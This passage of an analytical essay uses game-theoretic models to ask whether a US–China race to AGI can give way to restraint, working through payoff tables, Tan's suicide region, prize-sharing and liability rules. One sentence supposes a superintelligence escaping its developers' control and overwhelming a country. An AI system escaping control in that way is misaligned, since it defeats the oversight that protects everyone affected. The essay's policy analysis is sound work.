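*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of games between the United States and China to examine when sabotage would give way to cooperation. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma played once, the two countries sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a country gains 1 by choosing sabotage, so both choose it and end up with 1 instead of 3. The countries in this game carry out the sabotage, much like the teams in Abecassis's war games, whereas MAIM's supporters hope that the threat will make it unnecessary.

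Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition helped countries cooperate in the earlier RAND model.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to others. To see one way this could happen, suppose that sabotage by either country prevents them from managing these risks together and lowers each country's payoff in the illustration by 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from leaving it alone. But a country whose rival is sabotaging it gets −1 if it retaliates and −2 if it doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and two countries already sabotaging each other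 have no reason to stop unless both stop together.

### The winner may be the likelier attacker

MAIM is mainly about a laggard that attacks to prevent a rival's monopoly on AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war and found a low probability of war overall. They judged that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

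A country that already has AGI would have more reason to attack a rival's AI programme, because it might expect its attacks to work more often and the rival's retaliation to do less damage. A rival that expects the winner to destroy its programme later has more reason to attack now, even if the attack is unlikely to work, or to race for AGI itself. The winner could promise to leave the rival alone, but would have little reason to keep the promise once nobody could enforce it.

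Beliefs about AGI matter a great deal because governments will decide before they know what it can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark draws on Burdette and Demelash's work to raise the dilemma of whether to explain to policymakers how much AI might change the world, since leaders who believe it may be readier to attack.

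The same beliefs may explain why MAIM is not yet visible in practice. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a decisive disadvantage, and that American officials assume the United States is ahead and will stay there. A laggard that isn't afraid of losing has no reason to attack. The leader then has no reason to fear an attack, so the threat cannot be restraining American companies much.

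### Surviving a rival's success

Mueller instead asks how a country can avoid being attacked. One approach is to defend, hide or duplicate its AI projects, or to weaken a rival's ability to attack before the rival can use it. Protecting the projects is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has missed. Weakening the rival first could start the war the country wants to avoid.

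A country can instead threaten to retaliate. This may be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, but the threat is less believable against a small or anonymous attack. Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI projects might not be enough to deter it either, because a country that is behind in the race may accept losing its weaker programme if the leader loses a stronger one.

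Mueller's remaining approach is to reassure the rival and reward it for not attacking, because some countries have started disastrous wars when peace seemed even worse, as Japan did in 1941. A country could share technology, be open about its AI projects, or even leave them vulnerable on purpose so that its rival feels less need to attack early. Delaney suggests that the United States could also reassure rivals by designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself this way.

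These approaches conflict because a country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller favours measures that make a country harder to attack without making it more threatening, such as better ways of identifying who is behind a covert attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.

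Some of the RAND critics have developed the protective approach into an alternative to MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to come through the transition to AGI safely, however the transition unfolds. Their strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, would have the country make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces.

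In the example, it makes coming second less frightening. Suppose a prepared country would get 30 instead of 0 if its rival dashed successfully, and the rival would get 70 instead of 100. Stopping the dash is now worth only 20 to the prepared country, so an attack with the original cost and reliability is worth making only if the chance that the dash is real is above 62.5 per cent, up from 25 per cent. The prepared country has more reason to wait for better evidence, and its rival has less to gain by dashing, though 70 is still more than the 50 it would get by waiting.

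Mazarr's version, called Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. A rival that believed such a promise would no longer expect sabotage if it raced ahead, so the plan relies on resilience and on neither side falling far behind. Mazarr thinks this is enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could disarm the other. If such a moment does come, the promises will have removed the threat of sabotage when it was most needed.

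Supporters of MAIM could also misread these preparations. If a rival hardened its AI projects while refusing to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient for defensive reasons, but a nervous government in Beijing could see little difference, and might mistake an American plan to survive a rival's breakout for preparation for an American one.

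Resilience also protects better against a hostile country than against an uncontrolled AI. Redundant data centres and stronger defences might help a country survive its rival's victory, but a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control could overwhelm even a well-prepared country.

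## Whether a catastrophe shared by all drops out of the decision

Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not slow a race, while Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues conclude that it can make restraint worthwhile. The conclusions differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival will do. Adding one payoff to Tan's model is enough to show this.

### The payoff missing from Tan's model

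Tan compares deploying first with coming second, but gives no payoff for the case in which nobody deploys. Zero is the natural figure, since nobody then spends anything, wins anything or causes a disaster. The table adds this payoff to the earlier illustrative figures (π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 200 and S = 0), with a prize V of 40. If both sides deploy, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects −29, the average of −18 for coming first and −40 for coming second.

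| This side's payoff | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 0 | −40 |
| **This side deploys** | −18 | −29 |

Tan's argument is about the right-hand column, where the rival deploys. A side in that position does 11 better by deploying too, however large D is.

If the rival is going to wait, D matters a great deal, because there will be a catastrophe only if this side causes one. Waiting is then 18 better than deploying. So the two sides are in an assurance game, even though a prize of 40 is well inside the suicide region, and a stand-down and the race are both Nash equilibria. Waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of deploying is below 62 per cent.

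The game changes as the prize grows. This table gives the range of V for each game, worked out from Tan's equations.

| | D = 200 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is best whatever the rival does | below 12.5 | below 12.5 |
| Assurance game | 12.5 to 62.5 | 12.5 to 512.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 62.5 to 112.5 | 512.5 to 1,012.5 |
| Both gain even if both deploy | above 112.5 | above 1,012.5 |

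With D at 200 and V at 80, for example, deploying alone is worth 14. Each side then deploys regardless of what the other does, and both end up with −13 when they could have had 0.

The suicide region and the assurance game cover exactly the same range of prizes. Tan treats the growth of that range as bad news, because two frightened rivals would race at a loss over a wider range of prizes. But for any prize in that range, both rivals could also wait if each trusted the other enough.

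This reverses the lesson about warning shots. Suppose V is 80 and a limited disaster persuades both sides that D is 300 rather than 200. Deploying alone is then worth −6, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Restraint also requires less trust when D is higher. With V at 40, a side should wait unless it thinks the rival's chance of deploying is above 62 per cent if D is 200, or above 78 per cent if D is 300.

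Tan also warned that the prospect of disaster could speed up a side that thinks itself safer than its rival. That is true if the rival is about to deploy. But suppose a side puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, with V still at 40. With D at 200, it should wait if the rival's chance of deploying is below 46 per cent. With D at 2,000, it should wait if that chance is below 77 per cent. The larger D therefore makes even a side that thinks itself safer easier to restrain.

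### Whether the rival is already racing

In the RAND model, as in Tan's, the shared catastrophe drops out of the decision once the rival accelerates. Tan accepts RAND's result for the period before a race, when countries can still choose to cooperate, but argues that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default.

In the example, this means each side thinks the other is more than 62 per cent likely to deploy. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the algebra. Also, the race visibly under way is a race to develop AI. A country spending heavily on development has not yet deployed a system that would decide the contest, and it could still stop.

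*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and argues that acceleration is the only equilibrium. One reason it gives is that leaders see losing the race as certain and immediate, but a catastrophe as uncertain and far off, so cautious leaders try to avoid losing.

Tan's formula understates that fear. With S at zero, a side that loses to a safe AGI gets 0, the same as if nobody had deployed, although Tan describes the loser as totally dominated. Suppose being dominated is instead worth −50. Coming second is then worth −80, and a side should wait only if it puts the rival's chance of deploying below 37 per cent. A worse defeat means each side must trust the other more before it holds back, but the situation is still an assurance game, as in the blog post that answered Hunter Ash.

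Rivals also race at a loss in a model other than Tan's. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They conclude that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

Even when the rival is certain to race, a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision only if a side's own choice can't change how likely it is. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because a state that pauses against an evenly matched rival still wins 18 per cent of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. Pausing is worthwhile in that model only if a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as winning is good. In Tan's model, pausing isn't worthwhile however bad the catastrophe would be.

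### How a stand-down can unravel

A better reply on Tan's side is that the zero for joint waiting assumes both sides wait forever. If AI keeps improving, both may expect V to pass 62.5 eventually, at which point going first has a positive payoff and each expects the other to dash.

In a rush at 62.5, the side that deploys first receives 0 and the other receives −40, so each expects −20. For two sides at V = 40 today, waiting is therefore worth −20 rather than 0, while deploying at once is worth −18. With −20 in the top left cell of the payoff table, deploying is better in both columns, so the game is no longer an assurance game.

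The rush then moves earlier. A side would rather go alone at any value above 37.5 than risk coming second in a rush at 62.5. If both know this and expect a rush at 37.5, each would rather go alone at any value above 25. If they expect a rush at 25, that threshold falls to 18.75. Every step halves the remaining distance to 12.5, where going first and coming second are worth the same. This is the undercutting in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, but the outcome is worse, because both sides get −40 when both could have had 0 by never deploying.

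These steps leave out discounting. A rush ten years away is less alarming than one next month, so two sides that expected one might wait for a while. But each would still want to move slightly before the other, which is enough to start the unravelling.

A cap on V would prevent it. If the two sides could ensure that nobody built a system worth more than 62.5, there would be no final dash to anticipate. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on how far AI may surpass people could work this way if both sides kept to them.

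A commitment would also work if it still held after V passed the threshold. It would have to bind both sides when V was 80 and each could gain 14 by breaking it. An agreement that lasts only while it suits everyone would not work, even if it suits everyone now.

Doubt about whether V will ever reach the threshold can also give a side reason to wait, though less reliably. With V at 40, a side should wait if it puts the chance of reaching 62.5 below 90 per cent. With V at 50, that chance has to be below 50 per cent, and with V at 60, below 10 per cent. Waiting therefore requires more doubt as V gets closer to the threshold, when doubt would normally shrink.

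Sudden progress is an exception, because this kind of unravelling depends on warning. Suppose V stays at 40 until an unpredictable breakthrough takes it straight to 80. Neither side can then time a dash for just before the threshold. A rush at 80 is worth −13 to each side, while deploying now has an expected value of −18, so even a side that was certain the breakthrough would come would rather wait. Abrupt progress may still be dangerous for other reasons.

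The argument also holds D fixed while V rises. This is hard to justify because a more capable system could presumably do more damage. In the example, D is five times V. If that ratio stayed the same, each extra unit of prize would add 0.8 to the leader's expected gain and 1 to its expected loss, so going first would never become worthwhile. With π at 0.8, expected gain and loss would grow equally if D were four times V. With π at 0.95, they would grow equally if D were 19 times V.

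### If the danger grows faster than the prize

When the danger eventually outgrows the gains, the same kind of backward reasoning can lead both sides to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk per period of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises with the technology level of the more advanced firm, and drops to zero once both have stopped.

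Early on, the gains are large and each firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, each wants to stop if the other does. Eventually the technology reaches a level at which even a firm whose rival had already stopped would want to stop, because going further would add a smaller percentage to its profits than the risk would take away. Either firm can safely stop there, because its rival will see this and stop too. The technology therefore doesn't pass that level in any equilibrium.

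In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops loses only what its rival could gain by going a little further, which the rival doesn't think is worth the danger. In Tan's model, the rival would go on to take everything. Fudenberg and Koh's result also requires each firm to see immediately that the other has stopped and to be sure that the other is rational. If each thinks it likely enough that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

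Company leaders have said things that fit this model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers would fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well. We would learn more from knowing whether either would stay paused if he could restart without being caught.

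Fudenberg and Koh later dropped their earlier assumption that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI's top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Firms can race at top speed or keep pace with safety research ("pacing").

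In one of their examples, safety research advances at half of AI's top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If that risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms race, and both earn more than they would by pacing together. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria, but both firms would do better by pacing. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

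The shared disaster still affects the decision here because the firm that is ahead controls the risk. If it slows to the pace of safety research, neither firm is in danger until its rival catches up. When the risk is high enough, this safe period is worth more to the leading firm than the lead it gives up, even if its rival will never slow down.

A higher risk can therefore move the firms from racing to pacing. But the model has no single deployment that decides everything, and a firm that falls behind still earns something, so it is a better guide to companies competing for customers than to two states that each expect the other to use AGI to dominate it.

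### The temptation near the end

Governments would presumably use a stand-down to make AI safer. If they succeeded, they would also make breaking the agreement more tempting. The table keeps V at 40, D at 200 and the value of joint waiting at 0 while safety research raises π.

| Chance that the system is aligned (π) | Deploying alone | Coming second | Both deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −18 | −40 | −29 |
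| 0.85 | −6 | −30 | −18 |
| 0.90 | 6 | −20 | −7 |
| 0.95 | 18 | −10 | 4 |

A side starts to gain from deploying alone when π reaches 0.875, but the two sides together gain from deployment only when π is above 0.93. Between those values they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a stand-down is weakest shortly before it is no longer needed.

At the speed of learning used earlier (λ = 0.2 a year), π reaches 0.875 after about 10.4 years of research and 0.93 after about 13.4. The agreement would have to hold for the roughly three years in between, when each side could gain by breaking it. A worse catastrophe delays this period but does not shorten it. If D were 2,000, the period would start after about 21 years and last slightly longer.

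The unravelling can start from this end too. If both sides rush at 0.875, each expects −12.5, so either would rather deploy alone at 0.83 and expect −10.8. But if both expect a rush at 0.83, deploying at 0.80 is better than waiting for it. Even two sides that trusted each other completely might start to worry once they could see that the research would succeed.

They will probably also disagree about how far it has got. If one side puts π at 0.90 and the other at 0.80, the more optimistic side expects to gain 6 by deploying alone. That side will be tempted first, and it may be wrong. Agreeing on what evidence of safety would be enough, before either side is tempted, would reduce this risk, though both sides would still have to keep to the agreement.

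A speed limit on AI development may hold up better than a complete halt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes a speed limit easier to sustain, because firms can advance along with the research and collect benefits on the way. Under a complete halt, a firm could still take the whole prize when the research is nearly finished.

### How much doubt restraint can survive

Even when a stand-down is an equilibrium, each side has to decide whether to rely on it. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test called risk dominance, which in a game like this one identifies the safer choice for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, which here means treating the rival as equally likely to wait or deploy.

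When the prize V is 40, a side that gives its rival even odds of deploying expects −20 from waiting and −23.5 from deploying, so waiting is the better bet. When V is 50, it still expects −20 from waiting but −17.5 from deploying, so deploying is the better bet, even though both sides would still be better off waiting together and neither would gain by deploying if it trusted the other to wait. The better bet changes from waiting to deploying when V is about 46, or about 346 if D were 2,000.

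This can matter even to people who are not very unsure about their rivals, because a tiny uncertainty about the payoffs can be enough. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games with two players and two choices, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They showed that as the errors shrink towards zero, the players have to choose the risk-dominant option.

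Suppose each side estimates V slightly wrongly. A side whose estimate is just under 62.5 will deploy, because its rival's estimate may be just over 62.5, in which case the rival will deploy. Sides with slightly lower estimates will then deploy for the same reason, and so on downwards. A similar chain of reasoning runs upwards from 12.5, below which waiting is always best, as each side becomes confident that a rival with a slightly lower estimate will wait. The two chains meet at about 46, so sides that estimate V at 50 will race, even if their estimates are almost exactly right and both would prefer not to.

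*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) applies this idea to war. In the model, two armed groups decide in each period whether to stay at peace or attack, and any attack starts a war. Attacking first is always better than being taken by surprise.

They separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group would gain by attacking a neighbour that would otherwise stay peaceful. The preemptive motive is what it would gain by attacking a neighbour that was about to attack. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither has a predatory motive. If each has even a slight private doubt about the value of peace, the preemptive motive matters too. For two equally armed groups, peace can then last only if a group would lose more by attacking a peaceful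 neighbour than it would gain by attacking an aggressive one.

In the example based on Tan's model, when V is 40, a side loses 18 by deploying against a rival that waits and gains 11 by deploying against one that deploys. Because the loss is larger than the gain, restraint can survive slight doubt. When V is 50, the loss is 10 and the gain is 15, so slight doubt is enough to end restraint.

Tan's cancellation applies to the preemptive motive, which D doesn't affect. The predatory motive includes the whole expected loss from catastrophe. A greater shared danger therefore makes starting the race less attractive, though it doesn't make anyone less afraid of coming second, so restraint can survive more doubt.

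Chassang and Padro i Miquel use the two motives to explain why only some weapons deter war. More destructive weapons make war worse for the attacker, which weakens the predatory motive. But they may also make a surprise attack much worse for its victim, which strengthens the preemptive motive. Nuclear weapons can destroy both sides so completely that it hardly matters who attacks first, so both motives are weak. Semi-automatic guns may do far more harm to the side that is surprised, so they can make war more likely.

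An AI catastrophe that struck everyone equally would work like the nuclear weapons in this comparison, while domination by a rival would work more like the guns, because only the loser suffers it. If the dominated side loses 50, the gain from deploying against a rival that deploys rises from 11 to 31, while the loss from deploying against a rival that waits stays at 18. The gain now exceeds the loss, so at V = 40 a slight doubt becomes enough to end restraint.

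Unequal strength can also help keep the peace in their model, even though it gives the stronger group more reason to prey on the weaker. If one group is far stronger, attacking first makes little difference to either, so neither has much reason to preempt. Peace still requires that the weaker group be able to do enough damage to make an attack unprofitable. In an AI race, a laggard that would lose everything to a safe AGI has no such protection, and only the danger of catastrophe would make the leader hesitate.

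## How much the winner gains and whether the prize can be shared

All these models depend on how much better it is to come first than second. In Tan's model, the difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I, where V is the value of the prize and S is the follower's share of it. If V is small or S is close to a half, neither side has much reason to hurry, however bad a catastrophe would be. Tan expects S to be close to zero. Several writers doubt this, and even if Tan is right, governments might be able to raise S.

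### Whether the winner could disarm its rivals

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not let its owner conquer a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. Conquest would require destroying all of those weapons in one strike or stopping practically all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of bombs at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Making an AI smarter would not supply missing information, and the defender could add decoys or move its launchers at random. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a city in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

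North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon infers that even enormous growth from AGI would not help a country take much territory from a nuclear power. The stronger side usually wins a war fought without nuclear weapons. With them, the outcome depends more on how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept, and a country fighting for its survival would accept a very high risk.

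The argument is most convincing about invasion. A nuclear threat is less believable over a disputed island, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize marginal territory. He also sees no defence against an AGI that could control people's minds, though he thinks such an AGI is fanciful.

If governments believed Fearon, they would be less afraid of being dominated and would need less trust to hold back. But leaders act on what they believe about AGI, as Mueller argues in the same collection. A government that expects its rival to disarm it has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is right. Nuclear weapons might therefore fail to prevent a race even if they would protect the loser.

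### Whether a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that coming first is not enough for a decisive advantage. They imagine AI improving through a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29. A fifteen-level lead would be hard to gain, because a country that fell behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. AI companies' security is generally at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would keep out the best-funded state hackers.

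They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone and 2 if both race. They cut the second figure to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the first to 3 because the winner may not dominate. This gives one country's payoffs as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. Joint restraint is stable only if it is worth more to each country than racing while the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring further benefits. If these raised the value of joint restraint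 to 4, a country should hold back if it thought its rival was at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI development isn't a race because, unlike the race to the Moon, it has no finish line. On this view, a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival or destroy the rival's ability to do AI research.

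They also argue that a leader that speeds up often makes its competitors speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

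Some technical leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that these leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

In most of their examples, companies learned from something a competitor had published or released. A company that kept its best system for its own use would give away less, although spies might still steal it. A four-month delay is reassuring only if the leader can't do anything decisive in that time.

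### When it pays to go second

If copying is easy enough, the follower may do better than the leader. In Tan's model this happens when S, the follower's share of the value, is above 1/2 − I/(2πV). With the earlier figures (π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200) and a prize of 40, the follower needs just over 34 per cent. At 35 per cent, the leader's expected payoff is −29.2 and the follower's is −28.8. Each side then does best to wait whatever the other does, so they don't need trust or a treaty to hold back. If the prize is 200, the follower needs about 47 per cent, because avoiding the deployment cost of 10 matters less when the prize is larger.

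A follower can save much more than the cost of deployment. Some researchers cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that each advance at the frontier is harder than the last, which makes catching up cheaper than leading. OpenAI began as a follower in this sense. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

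Customers don't always want the most capable model either. Arbel and Tokson point out that customers also care about price, speed and reliability, and that a shortage of computing power has pushed Chinese companies to use it efficiently. Users can switch models easily, and unlike a social network, a model does not become much more useful as more people use it. In commercial markets, S may therefore already be well above zero.

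China might also choose fast following for military uses, as Mueller suggests. But a follower needs time to copy, and a winner that could shut down foreign AI projects would not give it any. So fast following is a good plan only for a country that believes the winner's advantage will be temporary.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A short lead could become a long one if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose the leader reaches that point four months before its rival, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches it, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and remains four months behind, but those four months now represent ten times as much progress as before.

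Arbel and Tokson reply that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, unless the returns were exponential. In this example, the rival stops falling further behind but never catches up. The size of the gap depends heavily on how much research speeds up. If research only doubled in speed, the gap would be eight months of progress instead of 40.

A large speedup in research is hard to get while people still do part of the work. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work. Even then, experiments would take time and computing power.

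The best public evidence comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

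A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimated that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

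These figures may overstate the improvement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. People also still supply most of the ideas. Researchers credited people with every main idea they named from the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

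The models themselves have not improved at close to ten times the old rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, puts OpenAI's progress on an index of AI capabilities at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The first figure is only about 17 per cent higher, and the different periods may explain even that. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that from June to October the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably do grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts of runaway progress predicted.

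Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this could change quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expects many basic advances in training could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He gives mathematics as a precedent, because after one upgrade a model began to answer one long-standing question after another. But OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to earlier research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation.

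AI does not yet speed up research enough to turn a lead of a few months into one of several years. This is only weak reassurance about 2028, because the agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a very fast jump would make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose automated research doubles the prize from 40 to 80 but halves the chance of an aligned system from 0.8 to 0.4. The leader's expected prize is still 32, and going first is still worth 22 more than going second, but the expected loss from catastrophe triples from 40 to 120. The race is now much worse for both sides, but a side that expects its rival to deploy has as much reason to go first as before.

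### Sharing the prize

If the winner really would take everything, the two sides could agree in advance to divide the prize. Tan calculates the follower's share at which the preemption threshold rises to the level a social planner would choose:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the same figures, this is 40/90, or about 0.44. The table shows the intermediate cases. The planner's threshold stays at 112.5 because sharing the prize does not change its total value.

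| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 78.1 | 57.3 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 104.2 | 41.7 |
| 0.44 (exactly 4/9) | 112.5 | 112.5 | 0 |

When the follower's share is 4/9, all three thresholds fall at a prize of 112.5. That prize has an expected value of 90, of which the follower gets 40 and the leader 50. The follower's 40 equals its expected loss from catastrophe, and the leader's 50 equals the same loss plus the cost of deploying, so both expect a net gain of zero. If the prize is smaller, going second is better than going first, and waiting is better than either.

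This would also prevent the unravelling described earlier, because neither side gains by being first until V passes 112.5, and by then both gain from deployment.

Giving the follower only a fifth of the prize widens the suicide region, because it reduces what the leader earns and so raises the survival threshold by more than it raises the preemption threshold. The incentive to go first falls from 22 to 9.2 when the prize is 40, but a side that expects its rival to deploy will still try to deploy first.

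The necessary share rises with the danger, reaching about 0.49 if D is 2,000. Nobody knows D or π, so Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because a delay would do less harm than a catastrophe. But with an equal split, each side always prefers the other to pay for deployment, so both might keep waiting after AGI had become safe and valuable.

### Charging whoever goes first

Tan's other remedy is a liability that only the first mover bears, and in the paper's formula it pays only if its system fails. Tan finds that a liability of 2D, here 400, is enough, because the first mover then accounts for the harm to both sides. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, the expected payment is 80, which raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 112.5.

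It also raises the leader's own break-even point by 100, from 62.5 to 162.5. The suicide region moves up but stays as wide as before. If the prize is 120, for example, the leader expects −34 from going first and −40 from going second, so it still deploys at an expected loss to keep its rival from going first. Tan counts the region as closed because nobody deploys before a social planner would. That is an improvement for society, but the region is named for leaders deploying at an expected loss, which still happens.

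The liability would work better if the leader paid it to the follower. Each unit paid would then make the leader worse off and the follower better off, so a liability of D, half as large, would make all three thresholds meet at 112.5. In expected value, this is the same transfer of 40 that the follower receives when the two sides share the prize.

Tan's text describes a different rule from the formula. In the text, the leader deposits the money before deploying and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. A leader that deploys uncertified is certain to lose the deposit, so a deposit of 80 would raise the threshold to 112.5, and 400 would be far more than necessary. A certified leader would lose nothing, so its preemption threshold would return to near 12.5. The rule's effect would then depend on how safe a system had to be to get a certificate.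 If the certifier required a 95 per cent chance of alignment, the suicide region would be only about a fifth as wide.

Tan prefers the deposit because a court could not collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. But Tan accepts that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of worldwide ruin. A deposit is more practical for severe but survivable accidents. A smaller liability would still help, because under the formula every 40 of liability raises the preemption threshold by 10.

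### Who would make the winner pay

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, AI companies would promise now to give away much of any extraordinarily large profits they made later. The promise seems cheap to a company that thinks such profits are unlikely.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead. Without the clause, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity towards its rival chooses a safety level of 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.2. If both companies value donated money at 80 per cent of money they keep, and both pledge to donate 83 per cent of the winnings, the leader can make its system completely safe and still win. It then expects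 a payoff of 0.83, while the loser expects 0.67 instead of nothing.

The leader ends up four times better off by promising to give most of the prize away, because the rival no longer has much reason to cut corners. But this result depends heavily on how much the companies value the donations. If they saw no value in the donations, the clause would have no effect on safety. For the same reason, a clause that gives money to good causes raises Tan's S only to the extent that the rival values those causes.

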